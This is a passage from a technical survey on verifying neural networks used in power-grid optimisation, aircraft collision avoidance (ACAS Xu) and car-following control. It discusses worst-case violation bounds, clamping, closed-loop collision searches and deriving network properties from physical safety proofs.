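| Grid | Maximum demand | Generator limits, in the data | Generator limits, proved worst | Line limits, in the data | Line limits, proved worst |
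|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 315 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 buses | 1,251 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 buses | 23,526 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

For the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation was almost a quarter of the maximum demand, although the network's average error was 0.31% of the generators' ranges. No violation in the data was close to that large. Finding a worst case took less than five minutes on average on a laptop.

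The worst inputs lay at the edges of the domain, where some loads are at their minimum or maximum. On three of the grids, Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of each load to 68–92%, and every worst case fell by more than 80%. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider domain than the one it will be used in.

Training can also reduce the violations directly. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added generator violations to the training objective, which lowered the proved worst-case violation by at least 25%. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) restated the upper generator limit for verifiers that run on graphics processors, requiring that the smallest spare capacity among the generators never be negative.

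The full AC version of the problem is harder because power depends on products of voltages and currents. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) found bounds that were often more than ten times tighter than those a leading general-purpose solver found in the same time.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified networks for grids of up to 793 buses. Their larger design has three hidden layers of 100 to 250 neurons and predicts the voltage at every bus. They calculate all the other quantities from these voltages. The design is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty on the worst violation that linear bound propagation couldn't rule out. The table shows violations of the generators' active power limits in per-unit (pu),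 where 1 pu is conventionally 100 MW in these test grids.

| Grid | Plain, 5,000 tests | Plain, proved limit | With penalty, 5,000 tests | With penalty, proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The figure of 3,820 pu equals 382,000 MW, on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values to loose bounds and a time limit of a few minutes. The largest violations in testing hardly changed or got worse with the penalty, so much of the improvement probably comes from networks that are easier to verify rather than from smaller violations. That is still useful, because an operator can plan for a violation of at most 4.66 pu but not for one of up to 3,820 pu.

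The penalty also eliminated line violations on the 57-bus grid, where the verifier proved that none can occur. On the 793-bus grid, it lowered the proven limit on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 pu, or 35% of the normal voltage. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this may still be too much for widespread use. On the same grid, the penalty also reduced the match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses from 89.5 to 84.9%. The researchers leave limits on how fast generators can change their output to future work.

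More recent figures come from tests rather than proofs. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), one type of network exceeded the generators' reactive power limits by as much as 0.42 pu on average across runs, or 0.16 pu after training on augmented data. A model called LUMINA exceeded them by less than 0.0000001 pu, small enough to be a rounding error.

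### Clamping

Engineers can avoid the whole verification problem by adding a final step that forces the output into its range. For an output y and limits l and u, a *clamp* returns

min(max(y, l), u)

Clipping a network's output to the physical limits l and u replaces any value below l with l and any value above u with u. The range property then holds by construction, whatever the network has learned.

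The objection to clamping is that it hides the error that pushed the output past its limit. Suppose a faulty sensor makes an estimator predict a braking distance of 5 m at 30 m/s on the wet road. No car can stop that quickly, so anyone who sees the prediction can tell that something has failed. The clamp changes it to 45.9 m, which is plausible for an excellent road but 69 m too short for this one, and the rest of the system may keep using the estimator. A verifier that checks the clamped network won't find the fault either, so engineers lose the counterexamples that Pulina and Tacchella used for retraining.

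Defenders of clamping can reply that it bounds the error and adds almost no computation. Without the clamp, the estimate would have been 110 m too short. If the true value lies within the range, clamping can't make an error larger, because it only changes outputs outside the range and moves them towards the true value. The system can still give a warning by comparing the output before and after the clamp and raising an alarm when they differ. Engineers can also verify the network without the clamp to learn how far outside the range its outputs can go. The objection therefore applies mainly to clamping without an alarm.

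The reply depends on the range being right. The aquaplaning car from "Where derivations go wrong" needs about 390 m to stop, and a clamp with an upper limit of 144.8 m would replace a correct estimate with a dangerously short one. Clamping a braking distance only from below is safer. Clamping the rate of change is also risky. If the clamp allows 3 m per reading, an estimator that correctly detects the wet road needs about 1.6 seconds to raise its estimate by 49 m, and the estimate is too short until then.

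Clamping can also cause problems when several outputs have to fit together. Suppose a network meets a demand of 300 MW by assigning 130, 120 and 50 MW to three generators, but the first can produce only 100. Clamping its output leaves the grid 30 MW short. In the grids that Venzke and colleagues studied, one designated generator makes up any difference. If that were the third generator, it would have to produce 80 MW instead of 50, which could exceed its own limit or overload a nearby line. The designated generator already had the worst generator violation in 18 of their 35 networks, and in 24 the worst line violation was on a line connected to it.

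Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp generator settings but not voltages or line flows, which they don't control directly. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a more thorough alternative, in which repair or completion layers produce a solution that satisfies all the problem's constraints together.

Some networks have a guaranteed output range because of their last activation function. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that decide which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. A logistic function keeps each output probability between 0 and 1, but the resulting decisions can still leave people without electricity. The researchers therefore searched for the conditions in which a network's decisions cut off the most demand,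 even after operators adjust the generators as well as they can. For networks with up to roughly 10 million parameters, the search always found larger power cuts than random sampling did. It proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds, but can't rule out a worse one.

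## What proved properties missed in aircraft collision avoidance

Most of the properties discussed so far concern a single run of a network. ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues a new advisory every second, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole series. Its networks are among the most common test cases for verifiers. They satisfied most of the properties researchers first checked, but they can still steer an aircraft into a collision.

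### One advisory per second from 45 networks

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. They are most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

ACAS Xu bases each advisory on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the seventh is the previous advisory. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3° per second.

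The single network that first replaced the decision table took 50 times as long to evaluate as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. In the version that researchers usually verify, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. It takes the other five numbers as inputs and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

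### The ten properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties of these networks:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear-of-conflict score of at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict doesn't have the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated by 35 |
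| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Any turn | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way | Any turn | 42 | Proved on all |
| 5 | Intruder close, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated |
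| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

Property 3 reflects the physical fact that two aircraft flying straight at each other will meet unless one of them turns. It covers intruders that are 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4° of straight ahead, and flying within 2.4° of the opposite direction. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's is at least 960 ft/s. The property does not apply to the three networks for aircraft that have no current turn advisory and are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation.

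Property 4 places the intruder at the same distances and directions, but both aircraft fly the same way, with the intruder in front at 700 to 800 ft/s and the aircraft behind it at 1,000 ft/s or more. Property 5 requires the network to advise a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, 11 to 23° to the left, and flying the opposite way, with both aircraft at 400 ft/s or less.

Other properties express design preferences. Property 8, for example, requires the system not to switch to a new turn when the aircraft are far apart in altitude. The counterexample to this property revealed a real fault, because the network's output there differed from the table's. The researchers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

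They judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even if the intruder is distant. The property mistakenly ruled this out. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports 34 violating networks instead of 35, and calculates that for one of them, at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs violate the property.

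Ladner and colleagues still included the ten properties in VNN-COMP 2026, as 186 separate checks.

### Too late to turn

Property 3 covers only encounters in which no advisory can prevent a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are at the same altitude. A *near mid-air collision* means that the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally without vertical separation. In the property's input set, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they cover that distance in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time.

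Property 5 covers only an even later stage of an encounter, when the aircraft are already in a near mid-air collision. Its input set contains only distances below 500 ft, and it applies to the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation.

Property 4 leaves more time. The aircraft close at 200 to 500 ft/s, so the distance falls to 500 ft in 2 to 6.5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 1,000 ft/s needs a little over four seconds to move 500 ft sideways in a strong turn, so a strong turn could help in the slower approaches. But the property also allows a weak turn, which takes about six seconds to move the aircraft that far.

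The input sets are also small. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of each network's full input range, although real encounters aren't spread evenly over that range.

The researchers never claimed that these properties were sufficient. *Reluplex* leaves open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, two members of that team, call the properties "only sanity checks" that don't guarantee safety over time.

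### A closed-loop proof at two fixed speeds

Julian and Kochenderfer then verified the closed loop for HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system inspired by ACAS Xu. They fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, and divided the encounters into 74.1 million cells. A verifier determined which advisories the networks could give in each cell. They then worked forwards from the edge of the sensing range, finding every cell the aircraft could reach after each second, until the set stopped changing.

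The networks kept the two aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart indefinitely, as long as the intruder flew straight and the other aircraft turned exactly as advised. The neural network analysis took 227 processor-hours.

Slightly relaxing the turn rates broke the proof. After the researchers retrained the networks to give more alerts, the proof held with deviations of 0.2° per second. They couldn't prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5% of the distance. The networks may still be safe in these cases, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

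Other researchers analyzed the larger ACAS Xu networks, but only for small sets of starting positions, for example in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed loop safe for every starting position and every speed in the networks' operating domain. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system must handle harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

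Their method starts from collisions and works backwards. A collision has to end inside a circle with a radius of 500 ft, which is much smaller than the region where encounters can begin. They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft's relative altitude was changing. For each group, the program repeats these steps:

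1. Undo one second of flight, using the turn that the last advisory would have caused.
2. Round the resulting positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that only finitely many inputs remain.
3. Run the networks on those inputs and keep the ones for which a network really gives that advisory.

If no inputs remain, no encounter can lead to that group of collisions. If the program gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles), where the system isn't yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal starting position to a collision.

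One example ends with the aircraft 309 ft apart after a second of turning strongly right. One second earlier, they are 765 ft apart, and a network does advise a strong right turn there. The next step back puts them 1,726 ft apart, and after 58 steps back they are 62,001 ft apart and out of range.

Rounding could create collisions that the original system would avoid. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each starting position without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again. The method runs the networks without analysing their internal structure, so it works for any size or type of network.

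### Four collisions

The first attempt used a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred in the original system. Bak and Tran give full records of four, including two from later searches with restricted speeds:

| Encounter | Own speed | Intruder's speed | Distance at first turn | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
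| Crossing paths | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59,661 ft | 309 ft |
| Intruder approaching from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 54,540 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast own aircraft, changing altitude | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 53,264 ft | 499 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 35,436 ft | 471 ft |

In the second encounter, the system causes the collision. The aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and from the recorded positions and speeds, the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart if neither turned. But the networks advise right turns for almost a minute, which bring the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of a collision avoidance system compares the total number of collisions with and without it, so a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few.

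In the crossing encounter, the aircraft would come within about 490 ft of each other even without a turn. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but a near mid-air collision still occurs. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory. The recorded data support the additional advisory. After a weak right turn of 14 seconds, flying straight would have left the aircraft almost 1,200 ft apart, but the networks kept the aircraft turning and lost that separation.

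The networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle from −π to π, where both ends of the range mean directly behind. In the slow-intruder encounter, this angle goes from −179.3° to 179.4° about 17 seconds before the collision. The direction changes by only 1.3°, but the input jumps across almost its entire range. At that moment, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

One second later, the angle is back at −177.4°, but the strong right turn continues until the collision. The system selects a network according to the previous advisory, so one odd reading can affect every later decision. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause, although they don't report testing the same encounter without it. None of the ten properties checks for this fault, but an engineer could do so with a two-copy property that requires nearly equal scores at −π and π.

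None of the four encounters ever enters the input set of any of the ten properties. Properties 1 to 4, for example, apply only if the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 ft/s, and the highest such speed in the four encounters was 964 ft/s. The networks could satisfy all ten properties and still produce the same four collisions.

Some encounters are less serious than others. The fast aircraft is only 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit when the two aircraft lose vertical separation. In the first three encounters, the intruder flies at close to the speed of sound or faster. The slow-intruder encounter is more realistic, with the aircraft flying at about 66 and 231 knots.

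All four collisions come from an early prototype. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the operational system relies on certified tables. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that versions for unmanned aircraft can also advise a climb or descent, which these networks can't do.

### What random simulations would have found

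The collisions themselves were unsurprising. When Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters, the collision rate of their original single network corresponded to about 190 near mid-air collisions, compared with about 230 for the table. But those simulations included sensor noise and varied manoeuvres, so they couldn't show whether the system would fail under ideal conditions.

Bak and Tran ran random simulations under their own ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million encounters. They repeated each batch 100 times:

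| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At least 93 of the 100 batches with changing altitude must have contained no collisions, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe. Simulating 150 million encounters did not reveal the fast-aircraft collisions that the backward search found.

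In the simulated collisions at the same altitude, the intruder averaged 997.8 ft/s and the aircraft itself averaged 133.4 ft/s. (The paper's prose reverses the two speeds, but its examples match the numbers given here.) A slow aircraft can do little to get out of a fast intruder's way.

These rates don't predict how often collisions would happen in service, because the simulations sampled speeds and directions evenly across the operating domain. In real traffic, a drone flying at 80 knots rarely meets an intruder flying at 590.

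### Where the system was safe

Because most collisions involved a slow aircraft, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, the search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Lowering the range to 950–1,000 ft/s produced the fast-aircraft collision in the table.

The proof covers only a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before each decision. Engineers could build that rounding into a real system, and Bak and Tran expect it to reduce performance only slightly. The original networks, which receive exact values, have no such guarantee. The method also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone between checks, so guaranteeing safety at every moment would need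 a further proof.

The speed range is a more practical limitation. A speed of 1,000 ft/s, or about 590 knots, is faster than a typical airliner cruises, and a system for unmanned aircraft has to work at much lower speeds.

Bak and Tran also tested the ACAS Xu networks at the two speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. They proved that the rounded system is safe at those speeds, and the proof took 60.6 seconds on a large server. The same networks lead to collisions elsewhere in their operating domain, so a closed-loop proof at one pair of speeds is little evidence of safety at other speeds.

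### Replacing or repairing the networks

Boniol and colleagues later compared five of the 45 networks directly with the decision table. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of cases where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of cases where its advisory was a turn. An average over all situations would hide this difference, because situations that need no turn make up a large part of the table.

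The gap may be partly due to changes in ACAS Xu itself. The tables in this comparison contain nearly 90 million situations each, about 450 million in total, whereas Julian and colleagues described a table of 120 million. Their original single network matched the table on 90–94% of the situations that called for a turn.

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with *binary decision diagrams*, which store a table exactly by merging its repeated parts. The diagrams give the same advisory as the table in every situation, and a program can check their properties without approximation. However, the diagrams don't keep the other advisories' scores, which Julian and colleagues combine when several intruders are present.

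*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a compromise called a safety net. The system stores selected parts of the table as boxes of inputs. It returns the table's advisory if the current situation falls inside a box, and runs the network otherwise.

Both approaches make the system agree more closely with the table, but they don't prove that the table avoids collisions. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so some of the collisions they found could also occur with the table.

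*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead starts with a proof that certain manoeuvres are safe and derives from it the property a network must satisfy. The section "Deriving network properties from a safety proof of the whole vehicle" explains this method.

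## Deriving network properties from a safety proof of the whole vehicle

The ACAS Xu networks could satisfy all ten of their properties and still steer aircraft into collisions, because nobody had derived those properties from the way two aircraft move. Engineers can instead start from the equations of motion, prove which actions keep the system safe forever, and require the network to choose only those actions. This property concerns a single decision, so a verifier can check it without simulating any motion. If the network satisfies it and the equations are right, the closed loop is also safe.

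### Safe actions behind another car

Suppose a controller sets the acceleration of a car that is following another one, and the car in front drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the closing speed (how fast the gap shrinks) and B the strongest braking. Full braking reduces the closing speed to zero over a distance of v²/(2B), so the car can still avoid a collision if

p ≥ v²/(2B)

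The controller makes a new decision every T seconds. If it chooses a closing acceleration a, which is negative for braking, the closing speed at the next decision will be v + aT, and the gap will have shrunk by vT + aT²/2. The car must still be able to stop in time from there, which gives a condition on a:

p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2B)

Take p = 50 m, v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The car can still avoid a collision, since full braking needs only 40 m. Here is how three possible actions compare:

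| Action | Gap at the next decision | Gap needed then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 40.6 m | 30.6 m | Passes |
| Coast | 40.0 m | 40.0 m | Just passes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.75 m | 44.1 m | Fails |

After half a second of acceleration, the vehicle would collide at about 6.6 m/s even if it then braked fully. At the same closing speed, a gap of 40 m permits only full braking, a gap of 45 m requires braking of at least 2.4 m/s², and a gap of 55 m permits acceleration of up to 2.3 m/s².

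This keeps the car safe forever because the argument repeats at each decision. If the gap is large enough now, full braking passes the check, so the controller has at least one permitted action. Any permitted action leaves a large enough gap at the next decision. The states with p ≥ v²/(2B) form an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves.

The condition can miss a collision because it considers only the start and end of each half-second. Suppose the gap is 12 cm, the closing speed is 1 m/s, and the controller brakes at 4 m/s². Half a second later the gap is 12 cm again and growing, so the action passes, but the cars have touched in between. Teuber and colleagues, who use the same example, add a clause for steps in which the gap stops closing partway through. They also require the gap to be strictly larger than the distance needed, so in their version coasting from 50 m would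 fail.

### A monotone controller that crashes

It seems natural to require a following car to brake harder as the gap shrinks. Here is a controller that does so, with braking in m/s²:

braking = 3 − p/50

The network brakes harder as the gap shrinks, from 2 m/s² at 50 m to almost 3 m/s² just before contact, so a verifier would prove it monotone. But if the gap starts at 50 m and the closing speed at 20 m/s, the vehicle hits the car in front after about three seconds, at more than 12 m/s. Even constant braking at 3 m/s² would need a gap of 67 m to avoid the collision.

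The condition derived from the equations of motion detects the fault while full braking can still prevent the crash. The first decision passes because even coasting is safe at that point. The second, half a second later, fails because it would leave a gap of 31.0 m when the car needs 32.1 m.

### From a safe envelope to a property of one network

*Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for proofs about programs that control continuous motion. Engineers use it to describe a *control envelope*, a rule that permits a range of actions instead of choosing one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a simple case, in which the controller sets a car's velocity directly and runs at least every T seconds. The envelope permits any velocity that doesn't take the car past a fixed point. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can prove the envelope safe for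 an unlimited time. The proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, but doesn't establish whether a particular network does.

Teuber and colleagues fill this gap with their method VerSAILLE. It takes a proved envelope, the equations of motion, an invariant and a trained network. An existing tool converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new action. The property to verify is that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state inside the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds no violation, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, with no time limit.

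To find an envelope, Teuber and colleagues reuse proofs from earlier research where they can, while *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes envelopes from the sets of states that a system can reach. Such computations only cover a limited time. But if the controller can always bring the system back into a chosen set, whatever the disturbances, the argument repeats as it does for the following car, and the guarantee has no time limit.

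### Handling the squared terms

The car-following condition contains squares, so standard verifiers can't check it directly, and conditions for aircraft can be much more complicated. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, gets around this in three steps:

1. It relaxes each curved boundary to straight pieces, much as verifiers do for rotations.
2. It divides the inputs into regions and collects the forbidden outputs for each one, so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same region repeatedly.
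3. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks whether it violates the original curved condition or only the straight approximation.

The third step is feasible because a ReLU network is linear in a small region around any counterexample. In that region, a solver can replace the whole network with one linear formula, leaving only as many variables as the network has inputs. This step makes the method complete, and one of the aircraft proofs below depended on it because the approximation alone produced false alarms.

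The second step matters for speed. For one aircraft network, a simple expansion of the property could produce up to 39 trillion cases, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues implemented both methods in a tool called N3V and tried it on three kinds of controller:

| Controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 256 ReLUs | Unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs | 87 seconds |
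| Cruise control, retrained | Proved, except at very small gaps | 124 seconds |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | Proved for intruders in level flight | 17–21 minutes |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | Unsafe | 3.7–5.5 hours |
| Airship in gusty wind | Potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space | 4.1 hours |

In one of the cruise control crashes, the network made a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, although full braking needed a gap of only about 3 to avoid a collision. The researchers retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in regions with counterexamples. After two rounds, violations remained only at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over. The car in this benchmark is unrealistic, because its braking limit of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the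 units were metres and seconds.

The aircraft networks belong to the same family as ACAS Xu, but they advise climbs and descents instead of turns. Each previous advisory has its own network with 270 ReLUs. In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb, the network then tells it to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. N3V also lists all the regions that contain counterexamples, from 5,259 to 49,428 per unsafe network. Engineers could use these regions to retrain the networks or to decide when a backup should take over.

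The two aircraft proofs cover only intruders in level flight, and the analysis leaves out the "clear of conflict" advisory. When the researchers allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks too.

In a test, the airship had flown through 30,000 time steps of random gusts without crashing. The controller fails only after particular sequences of gusts that rarely occur by chance. N3V confirmed 72 regions with real violations of the envelope.

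Teuber and colleagues also gave the cruise control problem to four tools that analyse the closed loop directly. Only one proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. N3V took 124 seconds and covered every state except the small region near zero gap, for an unlimited time. The comparison favours N3V because its time excludes the earlier work of proving the envelope safe. But people only have to do that proof once, and can reuse it each time they retrain the network.

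### When the car in front brakes

The car-following proof assumes that the car in front never changes speed. If the car behind in the example is travelling at 30 m/s and the car in front, travelling at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s², the car in front stops after 10 m, while the car behind needs 90 m. The gap must therefore be more than 80 m, twice what the first condition requires. With the 50 m gap in the example, the car behind would hit the stopped car at about 17 m/s, even if both started braking at the same moment.

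The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance from the car ahead without defining that distance. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2026) define it as a gap that prevents a collision when both cars brake as hard as they can. They proved their results in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They model each car as a point (the front of the car behind and the rear of the car ahead) and assume that neither car reverses.

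Comparing where the two cars would stop is not always enough to rule out a collision. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the one ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². They would stop after 56.25 m and 50 m, so any gap above 6.25 m passes this test. But the car behind is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 12.5 m in that time. With a gap of 10 m, it would hit the other car while both were still moving.

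Rizaldi and Immler's checker handles this case with a separate formula. They proved that it accepts a situation exactly when no collision can occur in their model. A second version takes a range for each measurement and accepts a situation only if every combination of values within those ranges is safe. They also extended the proofs to account for the reaction time of a driver or computer. They suggest using their definition of a safe gap as a specification for manufacturers and for checking a car's planned path while it drives. An engineer could also use it to derive a network property without assuming constant speed.

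### Checking only the worst corner

For some systems, monotone dynamics (see "Later ways to bound the error") greatly reduce the computation needed for the closed-loop proof itself. In road traffic, for example, more cars on one stretch usually don't lead to fewer cars further along.

Suppose half of the queue at a traffic light clears each minute and up to 10 more cars arrive. If 25 cars are queued and 10 arrive, the next queue is 22.5 cars on average. Starting with fewer cars or having fewer arrivals can't make the next queue longer, so this one calculation is enough to prove that a queue of 25 or fewer never grows beyond 25.

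For larger systems, researchers search for a *barrier certificate*, a function that is at or below a threshold in all starting states, above it in all unsafe ones, and can't rise past it as the system moves. For the following car, v²/(2B) − p is a barrier certificate, because safe decisions keep it at or below zero.

Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates*, train a monotone network to be the certificate. The upper corner of each cell of states is then the worst case for the whole cell, so they only have to run a simulator from these corners:

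| System | State variables | Simulator runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban traffic | 50 | 51 | 20 seconds |
| Freeway | 1,000 | 1,001 | 135 seconds |
| European power grid | 13,659 | About 13,500 | 250 seconds |

Three competing methods failed to finish any of these within 12 hours. For urban traffic, Nadali and colleagues also trained a controller together with the certificate.

However, the hazards in the two largest tests are unusual. The freeway counts as unsafe only if all 1,000 road segments reach a level of 30 out of 50 at once, so a jam on 999 of them would count as safe. The grid counts as unsafe only if the voltage angles at all 13,659 buses reach 45° at once. Defining the hazards this way helps explain the small number of runs. The freeway is safe if any one segment is below 30, so its safe states form 1,000 overlapping boxes, each with one worst corner.

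Monotonicity could support a more useful property, an upper limit on the level of every segment. Engineers can simulate one step from a level of 30 on every segment, with the maximum inflow. If no segment is above 30 after that step, none will ever exceed 30 from any lower starting point. If the test fails, they can look for a lower level at which it succeeds.

The method also assumes, without checking, that the system is monotone. In the grid model, raising the angle at one bus raises its neighbour's angle only while the two differ by less than 90°. Beyond 90° the effect reverses, and the corners are no longer the worst cases. Nadali and colleagues prove that for hazards of this kind, every safe monotone system has a monotone certificate. But their experiments use ReLU networks with non-negative weights, so training cannot find non-convex certificates.

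### Systems that are monotone only in parts

A good controller often breaks the monotonicity of the system it controls. Suppose two cars have the same closing speed but different gaps to the car in front. The one with the smaller gap brakes harder, so at the next decision it may still have the smaller gap but a lower closing speed. Neither state is then worse in every respect, so a check at the worst corner no longer covers both.

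In *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) require only the parts of the system, not the whole, to be monotone. They treat the effect of one part on another as an input and reverse its sign if necessary. For example, if a high level in one part lowers the level in the next, the second part receives the negative of the first part's level and responds monotonically to it. They prove that this works for any system in which the direction of each variable's effect on each other variable never changes.

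Each part then gets its own certificate, which the method checks only at the corners of cells. A certificate may rise in a step, within an allowance that depends on the part's state and inputs. A single matrix inequality for the whole network, based on how the parts are connected, ensures that these allowances never add up to more than zero. The sum of the certificates is therefore a certificate for the whole system.

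Alavi and colleagues tested this on a model of genes connected in a ring, in which the last gene suppresses the first. It took 0.4 minutes for 5 genes and 15 minutes for 50, with 62 samples per gene. As in the freeway test, the system counts as unsafe only if every gene is at a high level at once. Neither paper tests its method on a vehicle, so the following car only illustrates the problem.

### What the guarantee costs

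All these proofs depend on a trusted model of the physical system, or on a simulator and an assumption about its behaviour. In the car-following example, B = 5 m/s² is realistic on the dry road used earlier, but friction on the wet road allows only 3.9 m/s². After coasting for half a second, the car would need 51 m to stop but have only 40 m, so it would hit the car in front at about 9 m/s. The verifier's proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to the wet road because it assumes braking at 5 m/s².

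The guarantee also covers only states inside the invariant. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 30 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car is already outside the invariant, and the property allows any network output, including acceleration. Engineers therefore need a second requirement for these states, such as full braking.

The invariant excludes some safe states. Teuber and colleagues' version squares the relative speed regardless of its direction, so it excludes a car that is 30 m behind another and falling back at 20 m/s. Treating this case separately would avoid the problem but make the property more complicated.

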